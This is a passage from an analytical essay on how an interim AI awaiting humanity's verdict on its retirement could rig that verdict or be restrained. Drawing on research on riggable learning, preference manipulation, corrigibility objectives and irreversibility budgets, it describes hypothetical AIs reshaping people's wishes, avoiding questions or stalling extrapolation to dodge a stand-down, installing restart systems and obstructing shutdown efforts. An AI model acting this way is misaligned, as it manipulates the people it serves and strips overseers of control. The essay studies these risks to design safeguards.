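With two possible verdicts, the process is unriggable only if the expected chance of a stand-down is the same whatever the AI does. If the chance is 0.4 when the AI stays in the background but 0.1 when it first accustoms people to its service, the process is riggable. An honest survey can also move the AI's estimate of that chance, perhaps to 0.7 or 0.1 with equal probability, but the average is still 0.4.

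The AI has a reason to rig the verdict if it can score higher under one verdict than the other. For example, it might be able to score 10 if people want it to continue and 1 if they want it to stand down, while accustoming people to its service lowers its score by 2 points under either verdict.

| Early conduct | Chance of a stand-down | Score if it continues | Score if it stands down | Expected score |
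|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the background | 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Accustom people to its service | 0.1 | 8 | −1 | 7.1 |

Accustoming people gets the AI less reward under either verdict, but the AI prefers it because it makes the easier verdict more likely. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They proved that the best policy under an unriggable process never does this, and that a process is riggable if and only if relabeling its reward functions could make the best policy do it.

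Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it earns its reward when its opponent wins. The chance of each reward function stays at one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easy. In the same way, an AI could keep the chance of a stand-down at one half while reversing every verdict. Armstrong and colleagues also proved that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, over a larger set of possible worlds, that leads to the same optimal behaviour. But the counterpart may contain goals that nobody intended, such as, in the child's case, one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

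The paper also describes simple agents trained on the career example in a small gridworld, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. In one test, both parents would have said doctor, and the agent could learn this in training, but it never asked them. This left it undecided, so it could collect the banker's money and count half of it, for an apparent score of 4.9. Its score was −0.1 under the doctor's reward function, which was the correct one. An agent that couldn't influence its goal went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. An interim AI with the same flaw as the first agent might foresee a verdict to stand down and avoid it by never finishing the extrapolation, without needing to deceive anyone.

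When each combination of answers was equally likely, the agent asked the father because he was nearer, although the researchers had made the mother's answer the correct one. Its true average score was 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the agent that asked the mother. These are toy worlds with two goals, so they show that the failures are possible but not how often they would occur in a more capable system.

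Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is a problem for CEV because programmers would have to settle much of the procedure in advance to make the verdict independent of the AI's conduct, but the initial dynamic was supposed to let humanity correct the programmers' mistakes.

### Wishes that adapt to what is available

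An AI can change people's wishes without trying to. In the fable that gives Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) its title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If all that matters is whether the fox gets what he wants, he loses nothing by going without. Elster objected that the fox dislikes the grapes only because he can't have them, so his dislike can't justify keeping them from him. Elster called such wishes adaptive preferences.

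People who see no realistic way to run their own affairs may likewise decide that self-government was never worth the trouble. If an AI then reported little demand for a stand-down, it would be describing their present wishes accurately. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* points out that one can satisfy a wish by changing the world to fit it or by changing the wish to fit the world. Counting satisfied wishes doesn't distinguish the two. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) criticizes judging AI systems by whether they satisfy people's expressed preferences for the same reason.

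In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose reward function can change and an AI that can influence the change. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would initially rate this at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further dose at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the zero it gets by leaving him alone. They also prove, for a more general class of simple cases with two reward functions, that an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the changed person's long-run average rating can be higher than any the original person would give.

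Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such an AI. Each one either led the AI to influence people in ways they might not want or was so cautious that the AI could do nothing in many settings. They class CEV among the objectives that pick one reward function as correct, and note that even an AI pursuing the correct one may have reason to shift people away from it.

Their model has one user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question to whole populations, where the pattern of social ties and the differences between people also matter. This is closer to humanity's situation, since an AI that changed the views of a few million influential people could affect billions who had never used it.

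### Extrapolating from a record made at activation

The most direct protection is to record humanity's state when the AI starts and extrapolate only from that. Armstrong and colleagues compare telling an agent to pursue the goal someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago with telling it to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope in an hour. An agent given the second instruction can write the goal itself, but one given the first can't change the goal unless it can tamper with the envelope. Yudkowsky's essay partly supports a record, because it bases the initial dynamic on the billions of people "now in existence", but it doesn't specify what "now" means for an AI that has been running for years.

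A record leaves out everyone born after it is made. About 130 million people are born each year, so over a ten-year interim period it would leave out more than a billion people, who would live with the verdict longest. The AI might infer something about them from their parents, but they may not share their parents' wishes.

It may also exclude legitimate growth. Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people. An extrapolation from 1800 might have predicted the later change in attitudes, or might have missed it if the change depended on arguments, friendships and political struggles that nobody could foresee.

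Carroll and colleagues show a further problem with using a person's initial wishes directly. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one won't make him happy. An AI that follows his initial wishes encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate it. If Bob already believed conspiracy theories when the AI recorded his wishes, it would keep promoting them to him, and would persuade him again if he stopped believing them. Extrapolation should reduce this problem by correcting Bob's false beliefs. But if earlier AI systems had influenced people before their wishes were recorded, the record would reflect that influence too.

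Nobody could make a complete record, either. If the AI discovers in its fifth year that the verdict depends on how people originally felt about something the record omits, it would have to guess or ask people who have since changed.

### Asking what people would have wanted

The AI could instead ask what people would have chosen if it had not built its early works. In the envelope example, the agent pursues the goal that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched it on. It can still write its own message, but the message tells it nothing about that. Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a general method. Designers pick a default policy *π*, and the AI works out what it would have learned by following it:

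$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

This method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Unlike a record, it can include later generations and the changes people would have gone through on their own.

However, the designers' choice of default can decide the verdict. In the gridworld, the mother's answer counted as correct because the default was to walk to her. If the default had been to ask the father, his answer would have counted as correct instead. In the verdict example, the chance of a stand-down is 0.4 if the default is "what people would want if the AI had stayed in the background" and 0.1 if it is "what they would want after an ordinary period of service". The AI can't influence either figure, but its designers determine which one applies when they choose the default.

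There may also be no clear answer to what would have happened without the AI. Suppose an interim AI ended an epidemic in its second year. Without it, millions of people would have died, others might have built a different AI, and couples would have had different children. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say in practice what would count as inaction by an AI. The question is more manageable if it covers only some of the early works, such as the companions but not the vaccines, though somebody has to decide which ones. The estimate also becomes less certain each year, because the AI can observe only the world it has changed.

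Even if the answer is clear, the people giving it might be worse informed. The counterfactual population have never lived with the AI, so they may fear things that never happened or miss dangers that became obvious. Carroll and colleagues similarly criticize judging an AI by the wishes people would have had without it, because this gives up any improvement the AI could have helped them make.

### Keeping contact to a minimum

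If the AI has almost no contact with people before the verdict, they stay close to what they would have been without it, so nobody has to reconstruct how they would have developed. Yudkowsky recommended something like this for a running CEV. He wanted an AI that would "shut up and help". He thought it would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies.

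The AI needs evidence about billions of minds, and it learns less about them if it can't ask questions, run trials or see how people respond to its help. An extrapolation from little evidence will have more spread and may fail altogether. The AI could gather evidence by watching people secretly, but if they found out, their view of it could change more than it would have through open contact.

An AI that stays silent also keeps evidence from the people who will judge it. They would know it mainly from rumour, and just learning that it existed might change how they planned their lives. Carroll and colleagues found that when they required an AI to leave people's wishes exactly as they would have developed without it, inaction was the only acceptable policy in most of their examples. An interim AI under that requirement could not run a vaccine programme, because people whose children it had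 saved would probably think more highly of it.

### When a changed wish should count

One could reply that people's changed wishes still count. If people have lived with the AI for ten years and want to keep it, overruling them in favour of their younger selves seems arrogant. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences people have adjusted to their options are fully rational and worth pursuing. Few people would say Yudkowsky's views were distorted when he "learned more, thought longer" and became unsure of his earlier belief that nobody should ever affect another person without consent.

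The reply is right that a wish isn't suspect merely because it changed or because something outside the person caused the change. But if that reasoning applied to every change, it would also justify Bob's conversion, and an AI could legitimize any verdict by making people want it.

The gap between 0.4 and 0.1 is a warning, because the extrapolation should already account for what people would learn by living with the AI. If the AI's service only taught people facts that the extrapolation had already supplied, the chance of a stand-down would be the same either way. So either the extrapolation poorly predicts what people would learn from experience, and 0.1 is the better-informed figure, or the service has changed what people care about. We can't tell which from the numbers alone.

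Carroll and colleagues found the same limit in their model. Its numbers also fit stories in which the AI's influence can seem welcome. For example, Bob might dread a course of therapy but be glad of it afterwards. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that we need to know how a preference changed before deciding whether an AI should follow it. A choice that reflects a well-formed view should count for more than one made without considering all the information.

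*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) offers a way to tell the cases apart. Elster had contrasted the fox with people who deliberately shape their wishes to fit their limits, which he considered healthy. Colburn argues that conscious choice alone can't be the difference, since people rarely choose to become hungry and hunger doesn't threaten their autonomy. He thinks the problem is covert influence, where a person could not hold a wish while being aware of what explains it. The fox could hardly keep believing that the grapes were sour if he saw that he believed it only because they were out of reach.

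For an interim AI, this suggests telling people how their view came about and seeing whether they keep it. Someone who wants the AI to stay because it cured her daughter can hear that explanation and still want it to stay, but she may change her mind if she learns that it steered her away from every account of life without it. A second check is to make self-government a real option again, with trained officials and working offices. If people who had dismissed it then become interested, their earlier indifference was probably adaptive.

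A trial could combine these checks. Suppose 40% of people in some towns want the AI gone before it arrives, and 10% do after five years. The towns then manage without it for a year. If 12% want it gone at the end of that year, people have probably learned something about its value. If the figure returns to 39%, habit more likely explains the earlier drop. But people who have lost the AI can talk themselves into not missing it, so they should give their final answer while they can choose to live with or without it.

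These checks are weakest when the AI has shaped people's ideals. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she were the kind of person who wanted to. Trusting that wish means siding with her upbringing against her. CEV gives weight to wishes of this kind because it extrapolates people towards who they wish they were. If an AI taught a generation to admire gratitude and be ashamed of independence, the extrapolation could therefore strengthen the AI's influence. People who grew up under its care would have no earlier self to compare with, and might still approve after hearing the whole explanation.

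For them, a record made at activation shouldn't decide the verdict, but it is a useful comparison. If the record points to a stand-down and the living want the AI to stay, people can ask what happened in between. If the experience of the living could as easily have turned them against the AI, their approval is good evidence of learning. If the AI chose what they experienced and could foresee the result, their approval is much weaker evidence that it should stay.

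## Rules for acting before the verdict

Checks on how an AI has shaped people's wishes come after the fact. A rule that applies from the AI's first day could prevent some of the damage, but it has to work before anyone knows the verdict. Such a rule could restrict the AI to computing the verdict, permit only reversible actions, allow it to help only in emergencies and with an abort plan, limit its total irreversible effect, or give it a mandate that lapses unless people renew it.

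### What the rules permit and how they fail

A computing-only rule lets the AI only study the data it has and work on the extrapolation. The operators enforce the rule by isolating the AI's computers. While the rule is in force, people lose whatever help the AI could have given, and a rival AI can act first. The computing itself may also do harm. Yudkowsky considered whether the AI might have to simulate people in such detail that the simulations became people themselves, in which case ending a simulation might kill someone. He discussed requiring that the simulations not be sentient, but worried that this could bias the extrapolation or prevent it from starting.

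If the AI may also take reversible actions, it can lend out equipment or run a service that people can take back. Engineers could enforce this limit by giving it only tools with a tested undo. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, uses the rule as a fallback when an agent misses a scheduled report to its operator. The agent may then take only reversible actions until the two are back in sync.

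A rule that allows an AI to take only reversible actions forbids publishing the recipe for a drug if the rule is read strictly, because nobody can withdraw the recipe once it is out. A looser reading permits a long series of small steps that nobody can undo as a whole. Sahoo lists such a series among the ways people lose control of agents, since each step can be minor and properly authorised.

An emergency rule lets the AI do more when people face great harm, as long as it can stop at any point with little lasting effect. Yudkowsky guessed that the more obvious a need is, the more likely people's extrapolated wishes are to agree about it, so urgent help is less risky than other early action. A court or panel that doesn't rely on the AI would have to declare when the emergency begins and ends, because the rule fails if the AI decides what counts as an emergency or if the emergency never ends.

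A lapsing mandate lets the AI do the things it lists until a fixed date. People enforce it by giving the AI permissions that expire on that date. The danger is that renewal becomes routine. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. The president both decides on renewal and holds the emergency powers. Someone other than the AI would have to decide whether to renew its mandate, and be able to refuse without forcing hospitals that rely on it to close.

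### Budgets for irreversible effects

A limit on total irreversible effect is an answer to the small steps that add up. In Sahoo's version, each action *a* has a score *ι*(*a*) between 0 and 1 for how irreversible it is, and the agent's total after *t* actions is

$$I_C(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \iota(a_j).$$

When the total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent pauses until a person authorises it to continue. Sahoo's worked example gives each of eight surveillance drones a budget of 5, which adds up to 40, but the drones also share a budget of 25.

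An agent that pauses only when it reaches the limit can overshoot it. At 4.9 out of 5, for example, it can still take a step that scores 1. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes the general point that stopping a program after it exceeds a limit may be too late, because an agent may already have taken irreversible actions. Sahoo also requires agents to present their planned steps with a forecast of the total, which would catch the overshoot if the forecast is right.

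Separate budgets also fail when many agents react to the same event. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives the example of fifty purchasing agents, each with its own cap, that see a supplier's price jump and all decide to buy at once. In its feasibility study, local checks approved every purchase, yet the group exceeded its risk limit by a factor of 2.4 on average, and by a factor of 48 with a thousand agents.

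The proposed remedy is a shared account, kept by a trusted program outside the agents. An agent reserves part of the budget before it acts, then confirms or cancels the reservation. With this account, every run stayed within the limit. An interim AI that delegates to thousands of subagents would also need a shared account.

It is harder to settle how much of the budget each action should use. Suppose a country could supply its hospitals from either its old gas plants or its old hydroelectric dams. Closing either one leaves the other as a backup, so each closure might score 0.2. Closing both leaves no backup, but uses only 0.4 of a budget of 1. The second closure should therefore score higher once the first has happened. *The Irreversibility Budget* identifies scoring that accounts for such dependencies as its central open requirement.

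People would also have to set the charges, since an AI that thinks a stand-down unlikely would set them too low. Some actions should be banned outright, because an AI could otherwise use its unspent budget to install a system that restarts it after every shutdown.

### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Outside controls work better if the AI has no reason to get around them. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AI five objectives in order of priority:

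1. Deference: the AI scores +1 for proposing an action and waiting for a person's answer, and −1 for acting without waiting or for switching itself off.
2. Access to the switch: it loses points for any change in the probability that its off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: it scores +1 if everything it tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: it loses points for changing its expected scores on a set of other goals, in an adaptation of attainable utility preservation.
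5. The task: it scores between −*B* and *B* for doing its job.

The AI maximises the sum of these scores *U*₁ to *U*₅, with weights *α*₁ to *α*₅ that decrease down the list. Large gaps between the weights turn the sum into a ranking:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

Here |*c*ₘᵢₙ| is the size of the smallest penalty the AI can incur for having an impact. If *B* is 10 and the smallest penalty is 0.1, the weights could be 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1. Acting without approval then loses 626 points on deference. The most the AI could gain on truthfulness, low impact and the task is 404 + 201 + 20 = 625, so no task can make acting without approval worthwhile. If all five weights were 1, acting without approval would lose 2 points on deference and could gain 20 on the task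 alone.

Nayebi argues for separate objectives with a proof that no single ordinary reward function makes an AI safe to correct in all the worlds it covers. In these worlds, shutdown earns nothing, the AI can tamper with its rewards to make them larger than any honest reward, and some disasters earn a positive reward. But Nayebi's own sum of objectives is also a single number, and in the basic game used to prove it safe, the AI can only act, wait or switch itself off, so it can't tamper with its rewards.

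Nayebi proves that in this one-round game, an AI following any optimal policy waits for the person, leaves the switch as reliable as it was, doesn't lie, avoids any penalty for impact, and does the task as well as possible within those limits. The proof assumes that the scores are accurate, the weight gaps hold and the AI maximises perfectly, but not that the overseer is rational.

To show that people also benefit, Nayebi has to assume two of Carey and Everitt's conditions, that the overseer is vigilant and that an immediate shutdown has an expected utility of at least zero. The second condition is about the world before the AI has acted, so it could hold even if people came to depend on the AI for food over the next ten years. Nayebi's low-impact objective is meant to prevent irreversible actions that people haven't explicitly approved, so an overseer could still approve an irreversible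 project.

A further theorem covers many rounds, imperfectly learned objectives, and new agents that inherit the five objectives. It bounds the chance that the AI ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The AI multiplies the value of each later round by a discount factor *γ*, and designers can meet the theorem's conditions by setting the weights alone only if *γ* is small.

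Nayebi puts the limit on *γ* at one third or less, depending on the smallest penalty, but it seems to be lower. The safety margin for low impact is at most *α*₄, and it has to exceed 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) times a sum of weights that is greater than 4*α*₄. This is possible only if *γ* is below one ninth. For larger values of *γ*, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards.

But a small *γ* weakens the guarantee. The bound on failure contains the sum of 1/*γ*ᵗ over all rounds, which at *γ* = 0.1 exceeds a billion after ten rounds. Nayebi also models gradual loss of control as a meter from 0 to 1. Even if none of the listed failures happens, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of the meter passing 0.5 within 100 rounds is at most 99.9%. So it gives almost no protection against the slow changes that could make an interim AI impossible to retire.

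Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break these conditions, but that checking a limited number of steps is feasible. This favours short mandates, because engineers could check the AI's behaviour for the coming period and repeat the check before each renewal.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Waiting for approval at every step would slow down an AI that takes a million actions a day. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that asks a human mentor for help only in some situations. The agent can't learn safely by trial and error, because an action it has never tried could have an extremely good result or cause a permanent disaster.

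Regret here is the mentor's chance of getting through *T* steps without a catastrophe minus the agent's chance. In general, if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks to zero, its worst-case expected regret goes to 1 as *T* grows. This means that in the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The result changes if the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that mostly follows what it has learned but asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Both its regret and its rate of asking go to zero.

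Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to an agent that also has to earn rewards, in a world where some changes are permanent and nobody resets it. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when each starts from the same state and goes its own way. An agent that falls into a permanent disaster therefore keeps adding to its regret. For a version with two possible actions, they prove

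$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \in O\!\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right),$$

$$\mathrm{Queries}(T) \in O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d + \tfrac{1}{\sigma} + \mathbb{E}[D^n]\right)\right).$$

Here *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, and *D* is the greatest distance between situations the agent meets. *L* measures how quickly advice becomes unreliable as situations differ, and *d* measures the complexity of the policy class. The number *σ*, between 0 and 1, is smaller when an adversary can concentrate the situations more narrowly. If *D* stays bounded, both quantities grow more slowly than *T*, so the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question go to zero.

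They may go to zero very slowly. Ignoring constants, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question is *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). After a million steps, that is about 3% if *n* is 1 and 53% if *n* is 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because the agent would need a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations.

For an interim AI, the guarantee is also only as reliable as the mentor's judgment. If the mentor would approve scrapping the old power grid, the AI would learn to scrap it too. No mentor knows the verdict, so a mentor can at most teach the AI which actions leave either verdict possible to carry out. A surgical robot should eventually need less help, but people may want an interim AI to ask every time it is about to do something that could block a stand-down.

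### What law does while a decision is pending

Article 41 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice lets the Court order provisional measures, which preserve each side's rights while a case is pending. The Court orders them when it sees an urgent risk of irreparable harm to rights that are at least plausible. It doesn't have to know who will win, and a rule for an interim AI can't depend on knowing the verdict either.

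In the LaGrand case, Arizona had sentenced Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, to death without promptly telling him of his right to contact his consulate. On 3 March 1999 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent his execution until the case was over. Arizona executed him the same day. In 2001 the Court ruled that such orders are legally binding, because otherwise a party could destroy the rights in dispute before the judgment. But the Court has no police to enforce its orders, and Russia ignored its order of March 2022 to suspend military operations in Ukraine.

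Engineers could build a similar order into an AI's permissions, which would make it easier to enforce than an order against a state. But the Court is independent of the states that appear before it. An AI running the initial dynamic would be both the restrained party and the body working out the verdict, so someone else would need the power to restrain it.

Caretaker conventions restrain governments that may soon lose office. In Australia, once the lower house has dissolved for an election, ministers avoid major policy decisions, significant appointments and large contracts that would bind their successors, while officials keep ordinary services running. An AI awaiting a verdict could likewise sign only contracts that people can cancel cheaply and leave the appointment of its overseers to others.

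The caretaker conventions depend on ministers' good faith and can start too late. In September 2014, two months before an election and before the caretaker period had begun, the government of Victoria signed a contract for the East West Link, a motorway the opposition was against. The new government cancelled the project, and the state's auditor-general put the cost at more than 1.1 billion Australian dollars. An AI's caretaker period should therefore begin with its first action.

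Long caretaker periods also make the limits harder to keep. Belgium took 541 days to form a government after its 2010 election, during which its caretaker government joined the military intervention in Libya with parliament's support. Belgium still had elected politicians waiting to take over, whereas after a verdict to stand down there may be nobody with recent experience of doing the AI's work.

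The law of occupation applies to a power that controls a country without owning it. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 requires an occupier to restore public order and safety as far as possible, and to respect existing laws unless absolutely prevented. Article 55 treats the occupier as an administrator of public land and buildings, who may use them but must preserve their value. It may pick an orchard's apples, for example, but not cut down the trees. An interim AI under these rules could use a country's power stations, but it would have to return them in working order and ensure that there were still people who could run them.

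After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American-led Coalition Provisional Authority dissolved the army and opened most of the economy to full foreign ownership. A Security Council resolution had given the occupiers some wider tasks, but these changes are hard to reconcile with a duty to respect existing law. The Regulations also set no time limit on occupation. In 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel's continued presence in the Palestinian territory it had occupied since 1967 was unlawful, but the occupation continued.

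Occupation law protects an existing state, whose laws show what the occupier should preserve. Humanity as a whole has no such state to return to. People may also want an AI to help them change bad laws, and a duty to conserve like the occupier's would discourage it from helping.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In a 2012 article, Goertzel proposed an AI Nanny, a temporary guardian for the whole world that would give humanity time to understand advanced AI before building it. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would prevent technologies that threatened its mission. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly increasing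 its intelligence. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

The proposal directly addresses the danger from rivals, which a computing-only rule does not. But designers would have to specify goals such as preventing threats and respecting majority wishes almost as carefully as they would for a permanent AI. The Nanny would predict what most people would oppose, so an error in its predictions could remove the restraint.

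The Nanny's deadline also works differently from a mandate that lapses. Its term is 200 years, so nobody now alive is likely to see it end, and people who had lived under the Nanny for generations might no longer know how to manage without it. The Nanny would then hand over to another AI, so even an on-time handover wouldn't carry out a verdict to stand down.

### Three cases

Suppose an interim AI has to make decisions in three situations. It has designed a cure for a pandemic. A careless developer is weeks away from launching a rival AI that could kill everyone. A government offers the interim AI a contract to replace an ageing power grid with a cheaper one that only the interim AI could operate.

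| Rule | Pandemic | Rival close to launch | New power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only | Withhold the cure | Do nothing, even if no verdict ever comes | Refuse |
| Reversible actions only | Lend equipment; a strict reading forbids publishing the cure | Interrupt the project, which can then resume | Add removable equipment and keep the old grid |
| Emergency help with an abort plan | Give doctors the cure, help them produce it, then leave | Stop the launch, but preventing the next one may need lasting surveillance | Refuse, since there is no emergency |
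| Limit on total irreversible effect | Publish the cure at a small charge | Destroy the rival's computers, perhaps using up the budget | Build in stages and stop before people lose manual control |
| Mandate that lapses | Run deliveries until the date, then hand over | Watch for rivals until the date, with strong pressure to renew | Refuse unless people could run the new grid at expiry |

The emergency rule works best in the pandemic case, because doctors who have the cure can continue without the AI. A rule that allows only reversible actions could permit publishing the cure if it protected people's ability to retire the AI rather than every detail of the world. The power grid case is even easier, because the country can wait or accept a design that its engineers can run.

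The rival is the hardest case for the emergency rule. The AI could stop the launch by disabling the developer's computers, but if it then withdrew, the developer could start again or somebody else could copy the project. If there is a 5% chance each year that a new project comes close to launch, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 40%. To prevent every launch, someone has to keep watch for as long as people can build such an AI.

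An abort plan doesn't suit an AI that protects people through surveillance. People lose the protection whenever the AI stops watching, but they can't retire an AI that can't stop. The surveillance might also detect people organising to shut the AI down, and the AI could interfere if it thought they were mistaken.

The best solution is to separate the surveillance from the AI. A human authority could permit the AI to stop the first launch and watch for others for a few months. During those months, the AI would help train inspectors who track advanced chips and visit large data centres. The inspectors could examine computing equipment but not people's opinions, and the AI would lose its access on a fixed date. If the verdict was that the AI should stand down, people could retire it and keep the inspections.

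International nuclear inspections are a partial precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires them, took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Surveillance of AI projects might become just as permanent, but people would run it and could end it.

Human inspectors may not be good enough to detect a rival AI. Nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and a rival AI that needed little equipment could be harder to find. If only the interim AI could detect such a rival, people would have to choose between retiring the interim AI and keeping its protection. For that choice to remain theirs, the interim AI would have to train the inspectors before asking for more time, and people would have to be able to refuse.
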